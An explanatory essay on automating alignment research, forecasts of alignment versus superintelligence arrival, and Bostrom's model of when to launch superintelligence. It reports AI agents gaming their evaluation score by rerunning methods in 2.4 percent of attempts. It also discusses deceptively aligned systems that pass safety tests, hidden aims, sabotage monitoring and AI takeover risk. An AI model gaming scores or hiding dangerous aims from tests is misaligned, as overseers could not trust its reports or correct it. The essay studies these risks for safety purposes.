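Alignment research is short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study that Leike co-wrote, say that the field has far more promising directions than researchers to work on them. They gave AI agents an open problem, which was to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who have to supervise a superintelligence. The agents tried to raise this score:

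performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak supervision − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

A score of 1 means that weak supervision worked as well as training on the correct answers. The agents outperformed human researchers and reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000. But Wen and colleagues could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have if a superintelligence were working on questions that people can't answer.

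In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

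share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 percent would have closed half the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined several tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another would score 30 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. The agents never saw the questions, and the researchers used a further test the agents didn't know about to check whether the improvement was real.

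In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues report that the AI agents' best methods reduced all ten alignment failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers addressed, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers 20 percent. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

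The comparison gives the agents an unfair advantage, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. The improvements may also have weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, which declined somewhat in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The study's check for such damage was too coarse to reject the methods on those grounds.

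A smaller experiment is closer to what companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The result scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for 60 hours, but Opus 4.8 scored only 2 points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 had also been improving its results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

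The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, mostly by rerunning the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts and reported none of them as a winning method, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In 2023, Leike scheduled an automated alignment researcher for mid-2026, and in a narrow sense one arrived almost on time. But he had divided the work into running experiments, which he expected the whole industry to automate, and deciding what to investigate, which he thought alignment researchers would have to automate themselves. The agents in the August study could choose their own methods, but people chose the problems and built the tests. Chen and colleagues later narrowed their title to cover only "well-characterized" failures.

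### Why open questions are harder to automate

An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can test a hundred ideas and keep the one that scores best. No such score exists for questions such as whether a more capable system would hide its aims, and a wrong answer may look as convincing as a right one, so someone has to judge which arguments and experiments are worth pursuing.

Models are still poor at judging safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with 92 pairs luck could easily move that by 10 points either way, so the best model was hard to distinguish from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*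 and found that two other new models scored near chance. The human figure shows that experts often disagree too, so the test may partly measure whether a model shares their preferences. Still, the newer models were much better at mathematics and programming, and this doesn't seem to have improved their judgement of safety research.

Poor judgement is dangerous even if the AI is honest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince a company that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. The company would have to combine many results into one estimate of how safe its next system is, and the errors in those results are likely to be related. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

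Suppose five studies find a system safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 5 percent chance that they all share a blind spot, that chance rises to at least 1 in 20. A company that assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the risk of a missed flaw by a factor of about 5,000, even if it had estimated each study's reliability correctly.

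People could find such errors by reading the research, but there may be too much of it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes in dense jargon. Researchers who looked through the records often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also tended to misunderstand the purpose of a task when its score measured that purpose only roughly.

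Some failures are slow to observe as well. At half an hour per training run, an agent can make a hundred attempts in about two days. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked alone for five days, a hundred attempts in a row would take 500 days. More computers would allow more attempts at once, but the agent would still have to wait for results to learn from them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability once AI does both kinds of research.

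Leike argued the opposite in 2023. He reasoned that alignment would gain more if AI helped both fields equally, because far fewer people work on it. That would be right if the help were equal, but the evidence so far suggests that AI helps most where results are easy to check. He also wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, so that the same researchers could produce up to 100 or 1,000 times as much. The gain would be much smaller if people still had to judge a large part of the work.

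Some of the harder questions may be easier to automate than they look. Irving thinks theoretical research suits AI well, because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. His new non-profit, Resolution, plans to use mathematics and small experiments to study problems that arise only once AI surpasses human level. Even proving that a method can't work would be useful, because companies could stop relying on that method. People would still have to judge whether a proof's assumptions hold for a real AI system.

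Automated researchers could also start with measurable work that makes the rest easier to judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests using them to improve methods for supervising AI and detecting hidden aims. This is probably the most promising way to progress from fixing measurable failures to answering open questions, but each stage depends on the one before it. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes might leave little margin for error if the approach suddenly stopped working.

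### What researchers think remains to be done

Leike is among the more optimistic researchers. In 2023 he called alignment very tractable, because researchers had many good ideas that they could test and improve. By 2026 he thought the problem was unsolved but looked increasingly solvable. The studies he has worked on since then support his optimism about the problems that researchers can test.

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, agrees that current models are in fairly good shape but is still very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he writes that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an ordinary person would each want after ideal reflection, he would probably pick Claude's, though he calls it close. He thinks the hard part, overseeing systems smarter than their developers, is still untested. If so, good behaviour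 in today's models is weak evidence of how much work is left.

Irving, too, is concerned about the step beyond human level, where he expects a "phase shift". The leading companies plan to give their models a good character, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results closely. Irving thinks this could work, but he sees no compelling evidence that it will, because all the experiments so far have been on systems that are below human level in important ways. He gives the example of Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

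Sparrow was much weaker than today's models, and Irving accepts that training may carry over better as models improve. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, expected this when he and Irving argued about it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. They still disagree, because no experiment has tested a model that is more capable than people in every area. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) doubts that such disputes will be settled before it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, though he doesn't claim the number is precise.

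Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview, he says that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, which he gives about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year. He thinks better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations of models, and hopes AI systems will find a lasting solution during the intelligence explosion.

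Trying several alignment methods could succeed even if each one would probably fail. If three methods each had a 40 percent chance of working and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 percent. If all three depended on good behaviour carrying over beyond human level, they could all fail for the same reason, and the chance would be much closer to 40 percent. A company would also need to know which method had worked.

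MIRI is the most pessimistic. It expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding. On this view, the field would first need a different kind of understanding, so recent improvements in test scores are not partial progress towards a solution.

None of these researchers says how long the remaining work would take. Leike's four years was a goal for one team. Irving says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but that is the time available to act, not the time alignment needs. Christiano's hope depends on AI doing much of the work, so the timing depends on when AI can do it well enough and whether people can trust the results.

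The closest thing to a scale of alignment's difficulty is a graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which Hubinger uses. Its levels run from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the mathematical problem P versus NP in between. Apollo took eight years from President Kennedy's 1961 speech to the first Moon landing, with about 400,000 people working on it at its peak. Mathematicians have been trying to settle P versus NP since 1971. Automated research might shorten either kind of project, but researchers can't say whether alignment needs years or decades until they know which kind it resembles.

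## How much time is left if the forecasts are right?

There is no forecast for alignment comparable to the forecasts for superintelligence, so nobody can calculate how much time is left. If alignment needs several more years and superintelligence will probably arrive within two or three, alignment will probably be late. How likely this is depends on how uncertain the two dates are and whether they are correlated.

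### Why the gap between the medians misleads

Suppose, for illustration, that the median forecast is two years for superintelligence and six years for alignment. If both took that long, alignment would come four years too late, but it could still come first if it turned out to be easier than expected or if superintelligence turned out to be harder.

The useful quantity is the probability that alignment is ready first. To calculate it, give each wait a lognormal distribution, a stretched bell curve in which a wait of less than half the median is exactly as likely as a wait of more than twice the median. This shape suits waiting times, which can't be negative but can be very long. With a spread of 0.9, superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving between about eight months and six years from now. For alignment, the same range runs from about two years to nineteen. The probability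 is then:

P(alignment first) = Φ( ln(S ÷ A) ÷ (0.9 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))) )

S and A are the median waits for superintelligence and alignment, ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two waits, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Median wait for superintelligence | Median wait for alignment | Correlation | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
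| 2 years | 6 years | 0 | 19% |
| 4 years | 6 years | 0 | 37% |
| 2 years | 6 years | 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 year | 6 years | 0 | 8% |
| 10 years | 14 years | 0 | 40% |

If the two waits are independent, alignment comes first about 19 percent of the time, even though its median wait is three times as long. If the medians were 10 and 14 years, the gap would still be four years, but alignment would have a 40 percent chance of coming first, because four years is small compared with the uncertainty in such distant dates. If the medians were two and six years but forecasters were much surer of both dates, with a spread of 0.3, alignment's chance would be only about 0.5 percent.

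Doubling the median wait for superintelligence from two years to four nearly doubles the chance that alignment is ready on time, to about 37 percent. Halving the median wait for alignment from six years to three would help exactly as much, because only the ratio of the two medians matters in this example.

A correlation of 0.5 between the two arrival dates lowers the chance that alignment comes first from 19 to about 11 percent. Alignment has the later median, so it comes first only in unusual cases, such as when the alignment problem is easy and capabilities progress unexpectedly slowly. That combination is rarer if the same causes tend to speed up or slow down both. If alignment had the earlier median, correlation would raise its chance of coming first, because superintelligence would then be the one that came first only in unusual cases.

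Even 19 percent may be too high. If people lose the ability to correct AI systems halfway through the wait for superintelligence, the median deadline is one year away and the chance that alignment comes first is about 8 percent. The example also assumes that researchers will eventually find a method. If there is a one-in-four chance that no method exists, 19 percent falls to about 15. The chance of a good outcome also differs from the chance that alignment comes first, because a company could build a superintelligence before anyone knew how to align it and get a good outcome by luck, or have a good method and not use it.

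### What happens if AI speeds up both kinds of research

AI that speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally brings both dates closer without changing which comes first. If it made all the remaining work in both fields four times as fast, the median wait would fall from two years to six months for superintelligence and from six years to 18 months for alignment. The ratio would still be one to three, so alignment would still come first 19 percent of the time.

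However, anything AI doesn't speed up, such as decisions by governments, courts and voters, would have to happen in a quarter of the time. A treaty that took two years to negotiate would have been ready at the original median date for superintelligence, but after the speed-up it would be 18 months too late.

AI may well speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because it has so far helped most with work that is easy to check. If it made capabilities research four times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, the median times would be six months for capabilities and three years for alignment. The chance of alignment being ready in time would fall to 8 percent, even though AI had sped up the research.

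Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people doesn't speed it up. *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI were 26 years away, a discovery that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work, because the remaining 24 years would be too short for the sequential work.

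The figures are invented, and nobody knows how much of alignment research is sequential in this way. New researchers may also start new lines of work instead of shortening existing ones. Unlike extra staff, though, AI can make each step faster. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would take two and a half years to complete a chain of reasoning that would take the person 25. It would save much less time where the next step depends on watching how a model behaves over several weeks.

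Capabilities research also has steps that must be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that these steps could slow an intelligence explosion or even prevent one. It adds that AI could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers, for example by improving its research taste faster than people can. Sequential work is therefore a problem for alignment mainly if alignment requires more of it than capabilities research does.

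### Paul Christiano's estimates

Some of the most alarming recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, who told Patel in November 2026 that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed development. He also put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

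Other figures come from lectures he gave in Toronto that month and from later reports. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an estimate of severe harm within a year, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an estimate for a longer period. The figures are easy to confuse because they cover different events and rest on different assumptions.

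| Event | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | One year | Nobody slows development | About 1 in 3 |
| AI takes over | One year | Developers may take precautions | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Misaligned AI ends normal life, including through collateral damage | One year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |
| AI takes over | Three years | AI companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

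Only the one-in-three figure assumes that nobody slows down, so dividing the 10 percent takeover risk by it doesn't give the chance that a superintelligence built within the year would take over. Christiano said the takeover risk would be significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed.

His main reason for expecting superintelligence so soon is that AI companies are automating their own research. Constantin reports that he also cited METR's findings about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016.

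Speed alone wouldn't cause a takeover, but Christiano thinks that developers would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that their risk assessment and governance might not be good enough for them to notice in time. Häggström (2026) reports in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano also expects things to end badly if AI systems can't find a solution to alignment that people haven't yet thought of.

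Poor security makes these problems worse. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company slowed down because its models seemed dangerous, a thief could use its methods to carry on. He thinks fixing the security would take months, possibly 6 to 12. By his own estimate, there is a substantial chance that superintelligence would arrive before the fix was finished, even if work on it started immediately.

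These estimates are one expert's judgement, not the output of a model. They rest partly on the METR assessment that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates in November, so the two forecasts are not independent. Ege Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with both Christiano and Kokotajlo was about how likely a software-only intelligence explosion is. Wilkins objects that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines the warning, but that objection is about what Christiano should do, not whether the estimates are right.

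In the illustrative example, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year corresponds to a median wait of about 18 months. If the median wait for alignment is still six years, the chance that alignment comes before superintelligence would be about 13 percent.

### What follows from a date of 2027, 2030 or after 2040

The example can also give the chance that alignment is ready by a particular date.

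| Superintelligence arrives at the end of | Wait from now | Chance that alignment is ready, if the waits are independent | Chance with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | 2% | 3% |
| 2030 | 4 years | 33% | 17% |
| 2040 | 14 years | 83% | 44% |

If the date is 2027, people will have roughly the knowledge, laws and institutions they have now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers what the world would look like if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies would very likely get there first, mainly through better software. There would be no binding international agreement, and governments and most industries would have made little use of AI. People working on AI safety would have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.

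New organisations would barely have time to train their staff, so the most useful work would be detailed planning based on existing techniques. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher by 2027 and was concerned that so few detailed plans were public. In November 2026 Mowshowitz had still not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

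If the date is 2030, companies could spend a year repairing their security and still have three years left. Researchers could study several more generations of models, and the United States would have held another presidential election. By Forethought's rough estimate, work to prevent an AI takeover is most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. Researchers who can start immediately should focus on the earlier part of that period and funders on the later part, because projects that can use large sums take time to build.

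If superintelligence arrives after 2040, much slower projects become worthwhile, such as founding new research fields, teaching students who are now at school, or supporting politicians who are still in junior posts. Forethought thinks the intelligence explosion would probably be slower too, which would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI that people could still control.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Forethought thinks China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead by 2045, and worries that authoritarian governments would then have more influence over the future. Today's models may also be unusually easy to align, because they first learn from human writing and so acquire a good understanding of human values, which systems built on a different design might lack.

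A late date for superintelligence is less reassuring if the time it takes is correlated with the time alignment takes. If superintelligence takes until 2040 because AI research in general is hard, alignment research is probably hard too. In the example, this correlation lowers the chance that alignment is ready by 2040 from 83 to 44 percent. But if people choose to delay superintelligence, the later date doesn't imply that alignment is any harder than they thought.

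It may be unclear for some time which of these dates is right. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he told Patel that by next year he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Impressive progress in 2027 would therefore not rule out superintelligence still being far off.

### Planning without knowing the date

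In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argues that the deadline for preventing a catastrophe should be the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 10 percent, rather than the median year, because the whole world is at stake. Adapting Stuart Russell's comparison, he writes that humanity would be doing far more about a 10 percent chance of aliens landing this year than it is doing about AI.

This rule makes it easier for forecasters with different medians to agree. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts for the Automated Coder, the three medians were more than two years apart, but the 10 percent dates were within five months of each other. In the illustrative example, the probability of superintelligence reaches 10 percent in about eight months, although the median is two years away.

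Colbourn estimated a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2026. One reader objected that the underlying forecasts were for a system that could pass a few tests, including school-level mathematics and an old video game, and that such a system need not be dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system able to pass them all would be general enough to automate AI research. The objection seems right, since a developer could train one model for those particular tests. It gives a reason to doubt the 2026 date, but not to stop planning around an early one.

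There is nothing special about 10 percent, however. Preparing by a given date is worthwhile if:

chance of arrival by that date × loss from being unprepared > extra cost of preparing early

A threshold of 10 percent is right if being unprepared would be ten times as bad as preparing early. For a cheap precaution such as better security, the threshold should be much lower. A worldwide halt to AI development would be a far greater sacrifice, so its threshold would depend more on how bad people think the alternative is. Different precautions can therefore have different deadlines under the same forecast.

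Ord argues against choosing any single year for the arrival of transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In March 2026 his median was 2038, and his 80 percent interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks others should be similarly unsure, because well-informed experts still disagree and many of them also have wide ranges. In August he told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that his median was still 2038 but he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

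Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is no better. Ord recommends putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for them, while keeping some long projects going.

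Ord's example of a long project is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80 percent of its expected value. His argument is much weaker in the illustrative example with a two-year median, where superintelligence has about an 85 percent chance of arriving within five years and the book would keep only about 15 percent of its value. One reader who replied to Ord on LessWrong agreed that forecasts should be broad but still thought most people should focus on short timelines.

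A project's value depends on how much it could achieve under each date as well as how likely each date is. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if AI research were fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because extreme concentrations of power would be less likely. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The estimate comes from what Forethought calls a rough note, and the comparison doesn't account for which date is more likely.

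Mowshowitz sets a simpler test: a plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. A plan that needs five years fails, and so does one that stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback. If nothing decisive happened in 2027, a group that had spent all its money by that December, or had publicly promised disaster by then, would be much weaker in 2028. Research on current models can pass if it produces something useful within months and trains people who can continue for years.

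There is also a case for giving extra weight to futures in which alignment succeeds. *When you plan according to your AI timelines* suggests that in more than 80 percent of the cases where people build aligned AGI, they will first have secured more than five extra years, perhaps by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI system to help negotiate for more time. Even without deliberate delay, the median wait for superintelligence in the illustrative example is nearly five years in the cases where alignment comes first, instead of two. This is a reason to do some work that would be useful only if there is more time, but not to assume that there will be.

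### Greenblatt's plans for different lead times

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out plans for reducing the risk of misalignment that depend on how much time people are willing to spend on it. Plan A assumes the most political will and Plan D the least. The table applies the plans to the illustrative example, assuming that superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027 and that all of the delay is spent on alignment.

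| Plan | Situation | Extra time | Chance that alignment is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement slows AI development | About 10 years | 75% |
| B | The US government makes protecting its companies' lead a top priority | 1 to 3 years | 11–33% |
| C | The leading company spends much of its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 3–9% |
| D | The leading company spends little of its lead, but a small team works on takeover risk | Almost none | About 2% |

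The delays are Greenblatt's, but the probabilities come from the invented example. They probably understate what a few months could achieve. A month just before superintelligence could be more useful than a month now, because researchers would have much more capable models to study and use in their work.

The right work also differs from plan to plan. Under Plan D, ten to thirty people with a small share of the company's computing power need measures undemanding enough for a reluctant employer to accept, such as monitoring AI agents for sabotage. Under Plan A, researchers could attempt work that takes years and might fail. Most people can't tell in advance which situation they will be in, and a lead can disappear quickly if a rival catches up or steals the leading company's methods. A safety team that expects Plan C therefore has good reason to prepare the least demanding measures first,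 so that they are ready if its company turns out to have no lead.

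## If the date could be chosen, when should the transition happen?

The best date depends on what people lose by waiting and on how quickly waiting makes superintelligence safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates this trade-off for people alive today and finds that they would often gain from an early launch, even at a considerable risk of extinction. He suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. His critics object mainly to what he leaves out. Whether anyone could carry out such a pause is a separate problem.

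### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of death that is small but keeps growing. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient will live many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

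In this comparison the disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

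His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

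Bostrom later stressed, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the 97 percent figure shows only that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The figure depends on everyone getting the long life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33 percent. If it gave 1,400 years to one person in a hundred and no extra years to the rest, the limit would be about 25 percent.

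### The waiting rule

People could also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. The yearly death rate is m0 before the launch (1 in 40) and m1 after a successful one (1 in 1,400). The risk that the launch kills everyone is p, and safety research reduces it at a rate s.

A short delay has two benefits. Everyone gets a little more ordinary life, and the risk falls in proportion to s × p. The cost is that some people die before the launch and lose their chance of a long life, which is worth (1 − p) ÷ m1 years on average. The best time to launch is when the benefits of a little more delay equal its cost:

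1 + (s × p) ÷ m1 = m0 × (1 − p) ÷ m1

Multiplying by m1 and rearranging gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + s)

If the risk is already at or below this level, waiting only costs lives. If it starts higher, at p0, the wait is:

wait = ln(p0 ÷ p) ÷ s

This is the same result as in Bostrom's appendix. The table applies it to a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Rate of safety progress (s) | Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 50% |
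|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | none |
| 0.03 | 3% | 44% | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 5 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 2 years |

An early launch is better if progress on safety is either very slow or very fast. When progress is very slow, waiting a decade hardly reduces the risk, and many people die in the meantime. When it is very fast, the risk becomes small within a year or two, and waiting longer gains little. Intermediate rates justify the longest waits, but from a starting risk of 50 percent, no rate justifies waiting as long as ten years.

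In the row where s is 0.1, launching immediately would give people a life expectancy of 700 years, half of 1,400. Waiting nine years would raise it to about 900, although under Bostrom's assumptions a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. The launch would still carry a 19 percent risk of killing everyone else.

Some readers objected that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it somewhat was. The figure greatly affects the 97 percent test but has hardly any effect here. If a successful launch gave people a million years instead, the launch level in the same row would rise only from 19 to 20 percent.

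### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Many people care less about benefits that are far in the future. If they discount each future year by 3 percent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years in present terms, while today's 40 years is worth 18. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent, compared with 97 percent if a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from nine years to 11. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

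A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If each year were twice as good as a year now, the 11-year wait would shrink to just under seven. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, it would be wrong to launch at a 50 percent risk that was falling by 10 percent a year, because a short wait would raise the chance of reaching that life by enough to outweigh the delay. With the same 3 percent discount rate, an immediate launch could be best only if the risk was below about 34 percent.

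Discounting can also bring the launch forward if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people don't want to put off the improvement. If life would only be longer, discounting delays the launch, because impatient people care less about the extra centuries and so accept less risk to get them. If life would be twice as good, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent and 5.7 years at a rate of 5 percent.

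The calculations so far treat 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, so most seem to value additional years less as they get more of them. Bostrom represents this with a curve from research on health economics:

value of a life = (length of life)^0.74

He applies the curve to years that he has already adjusted for quality and discounted. On this curve, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as valuable. The wait grows from just under seven years to 8.4, and the launch happens at a risk of about 21 percent, which most people would consider a huge gamble. The change is modest because the exponent of 0.74 implies only mild caution. That exponent comes from studies of choices about a person's own lifespan, not the survival of everyone.

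### Moving quickly, then pausing

It is unrealistic to assume that safety research will progress at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems. The results below are for one of his scenarios, with a risk of 50 percent when AGI becomes available.

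| Period after AGI becomes available | Fall in risk, as a yearly rate | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% |
| After that | 2% | Falls very slowly |

The first 16 months of a pause nearly halve the risk, but the next five years reduce it by only 6 more percentage points. The best pause in this scenario is therefore 16 months. It would be just under four months if the starting risk were 5 percent, and more than six years if it were 80 percent. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, most of the best pauses last between a few months and a few years.

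This is the basis for his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If a month of research on the real system is worth much more than a month of research now, it can make sense to hurry to the point where that research becomes possible and take the time to do it then.

The advice to hurry is harder to accept than the advice to pause. In another scenario, AGI is ten years away, and launching it now would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction, which falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. If nobody speeds up development, the best plan is to launch after 11.3 years, when the risk has dropped to about 16 percent. If AGI were available immediately, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to pause for 16 months and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. Moving quickly would bring the launch forward by ten years but add 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction. This calculation also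 assumes that researchers would make the same rapid progress on the real system without the ten years of preparation.

AI just short of AGI could also make the world more dangerous during the pause, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by raising the stakes between rival countries. That would be a reason for a shorter pause, though even doubling the death rate has a fairly modest effect in Bostrom's calculations.

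Safety tests would let the length of the pause depend on what researchers find. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know whether a new system's risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent and considers each equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20 percent risk fails a fifth of the time. Leaving aside any safety progress between tests, one pass would lower the developer's average estimate to about 20 percent, and one failure would raise it to about 80. The developer should launch soon after a run of passes and keep working after a run of failures. The expected delay is typically no more than a year or two unless the system turns out to be very risky.

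A deceptively aligned system could have a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still pass nearly every test, so such tests help mainly with dangerous systems that don't hide the danger. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Future generations and consent

The best date also differs from person to person. An earlier launch suits older and sicker people, who have less time to wait, and people whose lives are bad, who have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier date. He rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70, which would favour a later one. One of his reasons is that old people today value additional life highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining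 year of life in exchange for excellent health.

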